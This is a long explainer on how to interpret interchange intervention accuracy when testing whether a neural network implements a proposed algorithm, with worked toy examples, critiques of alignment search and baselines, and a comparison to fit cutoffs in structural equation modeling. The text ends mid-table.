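# How high must intervention accuracy be before claiming a network implements an algorithm?

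## What interchange intervention accuracy measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers can read every weight and every activation (the number that a unit produces on a given input), but millions of numbers explain very little to a person. So researchers look for an algorithm with a few named variables and steps, and argue that the network implements it. For instance, a network that adds three numbers might first add two of them and then add the third to the result.

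To test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, researchers commonly run the network on one input, overwrite part of its internal state with the state it has on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They repeat this many times and report the share of trials in which the network and algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), or intervention accuracy for short.

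Researchers have not agreed on how high interchange intervention accuracy must be before a study can claim that a network implements an algorithm. A reported accuracy of 90 percent, for example, is hard to judge without knowing how the study arrived at it.

### Two causal models and a map between them

To compare a network with an algorithm, we need to describe both in the same form, and causal models let us do that. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) uses causal models to describe both symbolic programs and neural networks. In the adding example, the algorithm's variables are the three inputs, the intermediate sum and the total, and its rules are the two additions. The network's variables are its activations, and its weights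 determine its rules.

Both models allow interventions. To intervene is to fix a variable at a chosen value, overriding the rule that would normally set it, and then recompute everything downstream. Economists and climate scientists can rarely do this to the systems they study. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can, by contrast, measure and set the small parts of a neural network exactly.

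An alignment connects the two models by assigning a part of the network's activations to each variable of the algorithm. The part can be one unit, a group of units, or a direction across many units. The alignment is obvious for inputs and outputs from how people use the network, but for the variables in between it is a guess that needs testing. A claim that the network implements the algorithm is therefore always a claim that it does so under a particular alignment.

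### One intervention, step by step

The adding network comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The proposed algorithm computes x + y and then adds z. The alignment maps x + y to a location L in the network.

The researcher picks a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). They run the network on the source and save the activations at L, then run it on the base with the saved activations written into L. The same operation on the algorithm sets the intermediate sum to its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, and leaves z at its base value, 3, so the algorithm outputs 12. If the network also outputs 12, the trial is a success.

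Wrong answers are also informative. An output of 6, the ordinary answer for the base, would suggest that the network doesn't use L. If L held only x, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L already held the full total, the network would output 15. One trial can therefore distinguish between several hypotheses about what L holds, though it cannot prove any of them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match as "a piece of evidence in favor of the hypothesis", and intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials that match.

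For one variable V of the algorithm, the formula in the 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues amounts to this:

IIA(V) = (1 / n²) · Σ 1[ Alg(b, s, V) = Net(b, s, Π(V)) ]

The sum runs over all n² pairs of a base input b and a source input s, where n is the number of possible inputs. Alg(b, s, V) is the algorithm's output on b when V is set to the value it has on s. Π(V) is the part of the network that the alignment assigns to V, and Net(b, s, Π(V)) is the network's output on b when that part is set to the activations it has on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. Many networks produce probabilities over possible answers, so the researcher uses the most probable answer in the comparison.

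With realistic inputs, researchers cannot run all n² pairs, so they run a sample. The later, more general definition in *Causal Abstraction* allows for this by treating IIA as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions. Two studies of the same network and algorithm can therefore report different accuracies if they draw their pairs differently.

### Right on every input, wrong on six interventions

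The 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is Boolean conjunction, where the output should be True only if both inputs are True. The proposed algorithm copies the first input to an intermediate variable, V1, and the second to another, V2, then outputs "V1 and V2".

The network codes True as 1 and False as 0 and has two internal units. The first computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.50 times the second. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1, and answers True if the result is above zero. On (True, True) the result is 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, so it answers True. The other three inputs all give negative results, so the network is correct on all four inputs.

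Now suppose V1 is aligned with the first unit and V2 with the second. The four possible inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping one of the two variables at a time gives 32 interventions. In one of these, the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and V1 is swapped. In the algorithm, V1 becomes True and V2 stays True, so the answer is True. In the network, the first unit takes its source value, 0.45, and the second keeps its base value, 0.50. The result is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, and the network answers False.

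These are the four swaps of V1 for which the algorithm gives True:

| Source input | First unit | Base input | Second unit | Result | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.50 | (True, True) | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (True, True) | 0.50 | (False, True) | 0.50 | 0 | False |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | (True, True) | 0.55 | 0 | False |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | (False, True) | 0.50 | −0.05 | False |

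Three of the four interventions fail. Swapping V2 produces the same sums and three more failures. The other 24 interventions, where the algorithm gives False, all succeed. In total, 26 of the 32 interventions succeed, so the intervention accuracy is 81.25 percent.

The failures come from the small weights of 0.05. In the algorithm, V1 depends only on the first input, but the first unit is also slightly affected by the second input, and a swap carries that effect into another run. Tests on ordinary inputs would not show this, because both units' values then always come from the same run. The combination of 0.45 in one unit and 0.50 in the other occurs only through an intervention.

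Geiger and colleagues then adjust the weights with a single training step designed to make the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The new network gives the same four answers as the old one, and its IIA is 100 percent. The algorithm describes the inner workings of only one of these two networks, even though they behave identically, so correct behavior is weaker evidence than high IIA. Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA in which the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

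The example also shows how little an accuracy percentage reveals about a network's failures. A network that always answered False would score 24 out of 32, or 75 percent, on these interventions. The algorithm gives True in eight of them, and the network matches it in only two, both with (True, True) as base and as source, so that the swap replaces a value with itself. The network failed every time a True answer depended on combining values from two different inputs. But four of the six failures are exact ties at zero, which the network's rule counts as False, and one small update fixed all six. The 81.25 percent accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the network is nearly right or wrong wherever it mattered.

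The score also depends on how successes are counted. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) count a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable of the algorithm. The conjunction network's six failures fall on six different ordered pairs, so under this rule 10 of 16 pairs succeed and the network scores 62.5 percent.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

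The score is based on a stricter idea, exact causal abstraction. An algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a network, under a given alignment, if intervening on the network always has the same effect as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Even one failure in 32 would break this relation, and the conjunction network has six. When the relation holds, a person can reason about the small algorithm instead of the network and always reach correct conclusions about the interventions the relation covers.

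Large networks trained on real tasks almost never meet that standard, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines a graded version. The researcher chooses a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarities into one number. If that number is above a cutoff η, the algorithm counts as an η-approximate abstraction of the network.

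IIA is one version of this recipe, in which similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 for unequal ones, and the statistic is the mean. An accuracy of α means that the algorithm approximates the network to degree α *on average*, over the interventions that the researchers chose to sample. An IIA of 90 percent could therefore come from failures scattered thinly over all inputs, or from perfect agreement on nine tenths of the interventions and none on the rest. *Causal Abstraction* mentions an alternative, due to Beckers and colleagues, that takes the largest discrepancy instead of the mean, so a single wrong answer in a yes-or-no task counts as much as a hundred.

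The definition supplies a scale with exact abstraction at the top, but it sets no value for η, so whoever uses it must choose the threshold. This seems deliberate. Geiger and colleagues argue that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation, and that for safety reasons some kinds of input might call for a perfectly faithful interpretation while others matter less. In the 2022 paper, higher accuracy likewise gives a person more "license" to reason with the algorithm, but the paper does not specify how much license is enough. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, bases the license to call an algorithm a faithful interpretation on the abstraction relation itself and introduces IIA separately as a graded measure.

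This vagueness matters little at the two ends of the scale. Li and colleagues suggest that with a near-perfect score the hypothesis may already be adequate, and that a score at chance means the alignment is probably uninformative. They call scores in between "especially hard to interpret". Their example is a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained to evaluate a logical formula. When they tested whether one location in the model carries the formula's final truth value, it scored about 0.78. That is clearly above chance, but they judge it far from enough to claim that the location encodes the truth value across all inputs. Most published scores that are open to dispute, including the 90 percent in the opening question, fall in this middle range.

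### Where the alignment comes from

Each IIA is measured for a particular alignment, which researchers have to find. In earlier studies, they proposed candidate locations by hand or had a computer try many groups of units, then kept the candidate with the highest accuracy. That search assumes that each variable of the algorithm sits in a separate set of units, but networks often spread a quantity over many units and use each unit for several quantities.

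*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for such cases. It illustrates the problem with another conjunction network, whose first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so that both internal units contain a mixture of both inputs. The network adds its units, subtracts 1.8 and answers True if the result is above zero. With (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, swapping the first unit gives about 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers False where the algorithm gives True. Judged by its raw units, the network does not implement the algorithm. But if the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate holds exactly one input. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives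 about 0.08, which is True, and every intervention succeeds under this alignment.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it. It rotates the base and source activations with an adjustable matrix, replaces a chosen number of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent (training by many small corrections) then adjusts the matrix so that the outputs match the algorithm's more often. Only the alignment changes, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

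IIA can depend heavily on how researchers search for an alignment. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and report whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. For the same network and algorithm, the best first-layer alignment from a brute-force search over groups of units reached an IIA of 0.60, while the best learned rotation reached 1.00. A low IIA may therefore mean only that the search missed a good alignment. A high IIA may overstate how well the network matches the algorithm, because DAS trains the alignment to raise the same score that researchers report, and a flexible enough alignment can fit almost anything.

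### What 100 percent leaves unchecked

A perfect score on every possible pair establishes a good deal, but IIA checks only whether the network's final output matches the algorithm's. The full definition of abstraction in *Causal Abstraction* also requires the algorithm's other variables to take the right values after an intervention. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticizes IIA as "oblivious to [the algorithm's] variables, its mechanisms, or its causal graph".

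An algorithm for adding four numbers might compute w + x, then add y, then add z. If a researcher swaps the value at the network location thought to hold w + x, and the network always outputs the total the algorithm predicts, the experiment still hasn't tested the location thought to hold w + x + y. The swapped value may have passed through that location, as the algorithm requires, or reached the output by another route. Swapping values there too would narrow the possibilities, but that is a separate experiment with its own accuracy score.

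What a given accuracy shows also depends on how close the swapped variable is to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences in which the model must name the right one of two people. Swapping the parts that write the name into the output gave accuracies between 0.985 and 0.995 for all three networks compared, including an unmodified one and one specially trained to concentrate the relevant computation. Swapping an earlier variable distinguished the networks better; in one of three repetitions, the specially trained network scored 0.965 and a comparison network 0.845. A swap right before the output tests only the last step of an algorithm, which many different computations can share.

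Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that agreement under interchange interventions is a weaker relation than constructive abstraction, the strictest definition, which requires agreement for any value a researcher might write into the network's parts. An interchange intervention writes in only values that the network produces on some input. That restriction is probably reasonable for explaining what a network does in normal use, but it means that a perfect score does not establish agreement for other values.

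A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that a variable is named correctly. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used DAS on BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". Then they searched inside the aligned activations and found that a part of them encoded the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The activations were therefore closer to a record of the two words, from which the network had yet to compute entailment. The network that compares pairs of objects had also reached 1.00 on the first test, but the same follow-up scored about 0.5 there, which is chance, so the name "equality" still fit its variable.

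## Choosing interventions, baselines and alignments before reading the score

The conjunction network in the previous section scored 81.25 percent with all 32 possible swaps counted equally. It matched the algorithm in 22 of the 24 swaps that leave the algorithm's output unchanged, but in only four of the eight that change it. The score therefore depends on the proportion of swaps that change the algorithm's output. With the same algorithm and alignment, the network would score about 71 percent on average if half the sampled swaps changed that output, and about 90 percent if one in twenty did.

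Researchers must decide which swaps to run, how to compare the outputs, which baseline to measure the score against and how freely to search for an alignment. It is best to make these choices before the test, because someone who has already seen the score can usually find a defensible setting that improves it.

### Mild and severe swaps

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) measured how much the choice of swaps can matter. Asiaee trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, then made reduced versions with only some of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. Each reduced network served as the proposed algorithm, with the claim that it behaves like the full network even under intervention. In each trial, Asiaee took two images and gave every kept unit a fixed probability of taking its value from the second image instead of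 the first. The trial succeeded if the full and reduced networks named the same digit after the same swaps.

Random pruning keeps units at random. Variance-based pruning drops the units whose activations vary least across the training images, and merging combines units by learned formulas. With 256 units kept, the shares of successful trials were:

| Method | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
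|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A fourth method sets the removed units to zero. It scored 0.105 at the higher swap probability, about what guessing among ten digits would give. It did no better with 384 units kept and a lower swap probability of 0.1, scoring 0.101.

At a probability of 0.1, a trial changes about 26 of the 256 units, and at 0.5 it changes about 128. After a mild swap, most of the state still comes from the first image, so both networks probably still output that image's digit. They can agree even if the reduced network has captured little of how the full one works. Severe swaps are a harder test, but they create mixtures of two images that never occur in ordinary use. Neither 0.954 nor 0.521 is the "true" accuracy of random pruning. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small range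 of interventions, from weak to strong, so that readers can see how far the claim extends.

The severity of the swaps also affects comparisons between methods. With 64 units kept, merging scored 0.929 and variance-based pruning 0.633 under mild swaps, but the gap narrowed to 0.462 against 0.364 under severe ones. With 128 units, merging led 0.956 to 0.917 under mild swaps, and the two were nearly equal under severe ones.

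Most proposed algorithms have named variables, so a swap replaces a whole variable instead of a random selection of units. The comparable choice is which base and source inputs to pair. In the adding network, for example, swapping x + y from (2, 1, 7) into (1, 2, 3) should change nothing, because both sums are 3, so a network whose output didn't depend on the location would also pass. Such trials would expose a location that also carried z, but they are no evidence that the location affects the output. A simple remedy is to fix in advance the share of swaps that should change the output, and to report accuracy separately for those swaps and the rest.

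Intervention accuracy also depends on which inputs are tested. *Interpretability at Scale* tested how Alpaca determines whether a price lies between two limits. One proposed algorithm checks the price against each limit and then combines the two results. Its best intervention accuracy was 0.86 on the ordinary mix of inputs, 0.88 on inputs that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on inputs that Alpaca got wrong. Testing only on inputs answered correctly is reasonable, but the claim then covers only those inputs.

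### Averages and worst cases

An average can hide a type of swap that always fails. In the conjunction network, all four swaps that should turn True into False succeed, and all four that should turn False into True fail. Anyone using the algorithm to predict which swaps turn the network's answer to True would be wrong every time.

Scoring by the single worst swap avoids this problem but is too strict for most large networks. Less strictly, researchers can instead group the swaps, such as by variable, direction of change or type of input, and report the lowest group score beside the average. They should name the groups in advance and keep them large, because the lowest score among many small groups will look bad by chance alone.

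Which score matters more depends on how the claim will be used. A good average may be enough for a rough picture of how a network usually behaves, but ruling out a particular failure requires the score for the swaps in which that failure would show up.

### Swaps that create unfamiliar states

A swap combines parts of two runs, so it can put the network in a state that no input would produce. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps along a learned direction can produce the predicted output by using parts of the network that normally do nothing. They called this an "interpretability illusion".

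Their toy example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x, and the first unit has no effect on it. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap in the source's value along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the correct result for a variable that holds the input. But the output changed only because the swap used the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to set the second unit, which is zero on every real input.

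Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful alignment may include some of those directions. Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion checks whether swapping only the part of a direction that affects the next layer has a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree carries the input to the output. Swapping the whole unit gives 5, but by their calculation swapping only the part that affects the next layer gives 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies this unit as an illusion.

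The figure of 1.8 depends on whether the researcher rescales the remaining part. If the researcher first stretches it back to full length, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also passes the test. Either way, the test does not separate the good direction from the bad one in this example.

Forbidding all unfamiliar states would also rule out swapping the third unit alone, which creates (1, 0, 5), a state that does not occur on any input. A better sign of the misleading swap is that it activates a unit that is otherwise always zero. Researchers can check for this by recording the normal range of each unit or direction, counting the swaps that leave it, and reporting accuracy with and without those swaps. Asiaee similarly notes that when scores have no upper limit, extreme values may reflect unnatural interventions rather than anything meaningful about cause and effect.

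Wu and colleagues also think that the evidence for illusions in real language models is weak. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a variable recording which of two people a sentence names first. In the MLP layers, their directions reached an IIA of at most 4.2 percent, while GPT-2 got 91.6 percent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got about 4 percent in the MLP activations but 70 percent in the main stream of activations that connects the layers.

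In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the network return the source's answer, so its success tells us very little about how the network recalls facts. These are good criticisms of the experiments, but the toy example still shows that a swap can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism.

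### How to compare the outputs

For their main results, Makelov and colleagues used a logit-based score rather than IIA. Logits are the raw values that a network turns into probabilities, and the score measures how much a swap reduces the network's preference for its original answer. Wu and colleagues show how this score can mislead. Suppose a network gives one name a probability of 0.505 and another name the remaining 0.495. If a swap lowers the first probability to 0.5025 and raises the second to 0.4975, the network still gives the same answer. But the logit difference falls from about 0.020 to 0.010, so the score is about 50 percent. In one of Makelov and colleagues' results, the score was 46.7 percent while IIA was 4.2 percent.

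Asiaee's experiments show a less extreme version of the problem. With severe swaps, at a probability of 0.5, one comparison scored 0.674 by exact agreement on the digit and 0.578 by KL divergence with a capped penalty for each trial. Sampling error could not explain a gap this large. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so it reflects differences in confidence even when both networks name the same digit, which exact agreement ignores. At swap probabilities of 0.2 or less, all the measures gave between 0.94 and 0.99, with no detectable difference between them.

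Exact agreement suits a claim about which answers the network gives, while a measure based on probabilities suits a claim about how strongly it favors each answer. Wu and colleagues welcome such probability measures alongside IIA. Researchers should choose the main measure before the test and report another as well when the swaps are severe. They should never present a percentage based on logits as the share of answers that changed.

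### What an empty claim would score

An accuracy of 90 percent means little until we know what a false or empty claim would have scored on the same test.

The simplest baseline is chance, which is 10 percent for ten equally common answers. If some answers are more common than others, a better baseline is to give the most frequent answer every time. Another baseline is to do nothing, so the network keeps its original answer. If the network answers ordinary inputs correctly, this baseline equals the share of swaps that leave the algorithm's output unchanged. The algorithm alone determines this share, so computing it requires no extra runs of the network. For the conjunction network, it is 75 percent.

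Researchers can also replace the alignment they found with a random one. In *Interpretability at Scale*, a random rotation lowered the accuracy of the two-limit algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53 at one location in Alpaca. Two other algorithms for the same task had random-rotation baselines of about 0.60, because fewer of their swaps should change the answer. So each algorithm needs its own baseline, even within one network.

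Other researchers apply the same idea to circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly perform a task by themselves. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, introduced a test that compares a proposed circuit with random ones. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. Then they count how many of 100 random circuits reproduce the full network's performance less closely than the proposed circuit does. The proposed circuit passes if this count is strong evidence that it would beat more than 90 percent of all such random circuits, which at the usual 5 percent significance level requires beating at least 96 of the 100.

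Larger random circuits are harder to beat. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained networks. The two from GPT-2 beat random circuits with 90 percent of the full model's connections. The other two, from much smaller networks, beat random circuits with 30 percent. But all four failed a stricter test, which requires a circuit and the full network to outperform each other about equally often, so beating random circuits is a fairly easy test to pass.

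Baselines can also mislead, depending on what replaces the removed activations. Shi and colleagues removed a circuit by replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered prompt. On two tasks, this did more damage than removing the entire network, but the odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead. A fair comparison needs the same kind of replacement for the proposed circuit and the random ones, and preferably results for more than one kind.

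Random alignments are a weak baseline if the researcher trained the real alignment to score well. A fairer baseline is an alignment trained in the same way on a network that cannot have learned the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* used an untrained version of LLaMA-7B, the model on which Alpaca is based. The untrained model got almost nothing right on the task, but the alignments trained on it reached intervention accuracies of up to 69 percent. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66 percent.

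### Rescaling the score

To compare studies with different baselines, we can express an accuracy as a share of the range available to it:

rescaled score = (IIA − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is usually the network's accuracy on the ordinary task, because a network that makes mistakes without intervention will probably make them after a swap too. Suppose a study reports an IIA of 0.90 for a network that is right 99 percent of the time. If doing nothing scores 0.50, the rescaled score is 0.40 / 0.49, or about 0.82. If doing nothing scores 0.80, it is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53. The conjunction network's 81.25 percent rescales to 0.25.

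*Interpretability at Scale* colored its charts on a similar scale, running from a baseline to Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. The best accuracy was 0.86 for the two-limit algorithm and 0.72 for a rival that stores both limits as one interval. Rescaled using their random-rotation baselines of 0.50 and 0.60, these become about 1.03 and 0.48, a much clearer difference. A score can exceed 1 because a swap sometimes leaves the network in a better state than it reached by itself.

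The formula has weaknesses. Some algorithms predict a network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and for those the ceiling should be 1. A narrow range between baseline and ceiling also magnifies noise. In the example with a baseline of 0.80, a 0.01 change in IIA moves the rescaled score by about 0.05, compared with 0.02 when the baseline is 0.50. A researcher can also always raise the rescaled score by picking a weak baseline. The safest course is to use the strongest baseline that makes sense for the claim and publish the raw accuracy, baseline and ceiling together.

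### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated an alignment may be. DAS uses rotations, but a researcher could use any reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if this function is unrestricted.

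The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct. For every possible output, each layer must have some activations that would produce it. The network must have room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in every layer. The network must also already solve the task without intervention.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove, for instance, that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely keep inputs distinct before training, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge exceptions, such as networks that cannot produce every output in their output set.

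The proof relies on the fact that a layer's activations identify the input. A complicated enough alignment function can therefore recover the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and put that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the function can map the new coordinates back to activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the alignment itself is then carrying out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence that the network does so.

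The theorem shows that such an alignment exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible alignments built from small reversible neural networks, first on the task from the previous section in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the equality variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With flexible alignments, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A flexible alignment still scored over 80 percent in a network with random weights.

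They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model must name the receiver. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible alignments reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn the task even with full training. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can already do the task.

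Flexible alignments have limits in practice. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, so the alignment had probably memorized something about the names. For another algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, accuracy on the comparison task stayed near 50 percent even with flexible alignments. They suspect that their reversible network was too small to fit this algorithm.

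### What restricting the alignment costs

The theorem no longer applies if researchers restrict the alignment, for example to rotations or other linear functions. A linear function can stretch, rotate and mix activations, but it cannot carry out an arbitrary calculation, so a high score depends much more on what the network has already computed.

Philosophers have long had a similar problem deciding when a physical system implements a computation. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early accounts held that it was enough for some mapping to connect the states of the two. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter criteria. Geiger and colleagues think the question of which mappings to allow is best explored together with generalization and prediction. That fits the Pythia results, where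 the suspect alignments failed on new names.

Restricting the search to linear functions is meaningful only because it assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear search may miss it and give a correct algorithm a low accuracy. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear storage, including one of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Others found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are less clearly a problem, since a linear function can still pick out the plane that contains a circle.

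Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma". Researchers may miss real structure with linear alignments or find structure that isn't there with flexible ones, and there is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. A linear alignment may be right if there is good reason to think that the network stores a variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to examine the trade-off.

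Sutter and colleagues' results somewhat favor linear alignments. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear alignments rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most flexible alignments scored nearly 100 percent throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this pattern favors linear storage. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

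*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later found a more direct problem with linear alignments. An alignment can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. The paper's example is a false algorithm in which the gender of the subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

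Suppose one unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman" but has no effect on the output. A second unit controls the verb and is −1 for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. If the base is "man", the source is "woman", and we swap along the direction halfway between the two units, both units rise by 3. The verb unit goes from −1 to 2, so the network outputs "are", as the false algorithm predicts. This resembles Makelov and colleagues' toy example, except that here the unit that changes the output is active on ordinary inputs, so checking for unusually active units is less likely to catch the problem.

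*Parasite Features* reports such alignments in real language models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers. The search used linear functions only slightly more flexible than rotations. High intervention accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful alignment, even when the alignment must be linear. This problem is separate from the possibility that several algorithms fit the same network.

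Researchers can still make these errors easier to detect by fixing the type and size of the alignment in advance, training it on one set of inputs, and testing it on inputs with different content. *Interpretability at Scale* trained an alignment with a price range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it with a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy stayed at about 0.95. In a similar test, which changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", accuracy was 0.83. The accuracy of the alignments found in the untrained LLaMA model dropped to zero on all such checks.

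Testing on new inputs is a good way to expose memorization, but it may not expose a parasite feature, because both directions the feature joins can carry over to new sentences. A useful control for parasite features is to run the same search for an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not implement, such as the one in which gender decides the verb. If that algorithm reaches 0.85, then 0.90 for the proposed one is weak evidence that the network implements it.

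## How structural equation modeling came to use fixed cutoffs

Good baselines and restricted alignments make an intervention accuracy easier to interpret, but researchers must still decide whether it is high enough. Social scientists have faced a similar question for decades with structural equation models (SEMs), statistical models of how measured and unmeasured variables relate. Like a proposed algorithm, an SEM is a simplified account that almost never matches what it describes exactly. Most researchers now judge the match by a few scores with fixed cutoffs, and the most widely used cutoffs come from a 1999 simulation study by Hu and Bentler.

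### A model with one unmeasured variable

The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale is a questionnaire that includes five items about negative feelings toward oneself. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* tests a model in which one trait influences the answers to all five. Nobody can measure the trait directly, so SEM users call it a latent variable, or factor.

The model has to account for the variance of each answer and the covariance of each pair of answers. A covariance measures how strongly two variables rise and fall together, and a correlation is the covariance after rescaling both variables to have a variance of 1. Five answers have five variances and ten covariances, so the model is fitted to 15 observed numbers. It has ten estimates, two for each item: a loading, which is the strength of the trait's effect on the answer, and a residual variance, which is the variance due to everything else that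 affects the answer.

Suppose two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and every variable is rescaled to a variance of 1. The model then implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the two answers, because the trait is the only thing they share. If the observed correlation is 0.60, the difference of 0.04 is the residual correlation.

The model uses ten estimates to reproduce 15 numbers, so it has 15 − 10 = 5 degrees of freedom. With 15 free estimates, it could have reproduced almost any data, and a perfect fit would have been as uninformative as the perfect score of an unrestricted alignment.

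Larger models work the same way. Software searches for the estimates that bring the implied variances and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. As Zheng and Bentler (2023), in *Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM*, explain, the most common measure of closeness is the maximum likelihood function:

F = log|Σ| − log|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

S is the matrix of observed variances and covariances, Σ is the matrix the model implies, and p is the number of observed variables. The vertical bars denote a matrix's determinant, and tr denotes its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If Σ equals S, the logarithms cancel and the trace equals p, so F is 0. F grows as the match worsens.

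A small F shows only that the model can reproduce the observed covariances. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, warns that a good fit doesn't prove that a model is correct, and that even a model with nonsensical estimates can fit well. SEM and interpretability research both have to decide how much misfit to accept, but in most SEM studies the researcher has not intervened on the latent variables, so good fit is closer to a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs than to its accuracy under intervention.

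### The chi-square test of exact fit

The oldest way to judge an SEM is to test whether it is exactly right. The test statistic is

χ² = (N − 1) · F

where N is the number of cases, such as people who filled in the questionnaire. Even a correct model has an F above 0, because a sample never matches the population perfectly. But if the model is correct, the data are normally distributed and the sample is large, χ² follows a known distribution whose average equals the degrees of freedom. A value far above the degrees of freedom is therefore evidence against the model. Researchers usually reject a model if a correct one would produce such a high value less than 5 percent of the time.

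A model with three correlated factors and five observed variables for each is fitted to 15 variances and 105 covariances, or 120 observed numbers. It estimates 15 loadings, 15 residual variances and three correlations between factors, so it has 120 − 33 = 87 degrees of freedom. If χ² is 130 with 500 cases, the test rejects the model, because a correct model would produce a value this high only about 0.2 percent of the time.

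That result depends heavily on the number of cases. Sampling error accounts for about 87 of the 130, leaving 43 as a sign of real misfit. Dividing by N − 1 gives about 0.086, an estimate of what F would be in the whole population. If we keep this misfit and change only the sample size, we can calculate the typical result:

| Cases | Typical χ² | Value needed to reject | Usual verdict |
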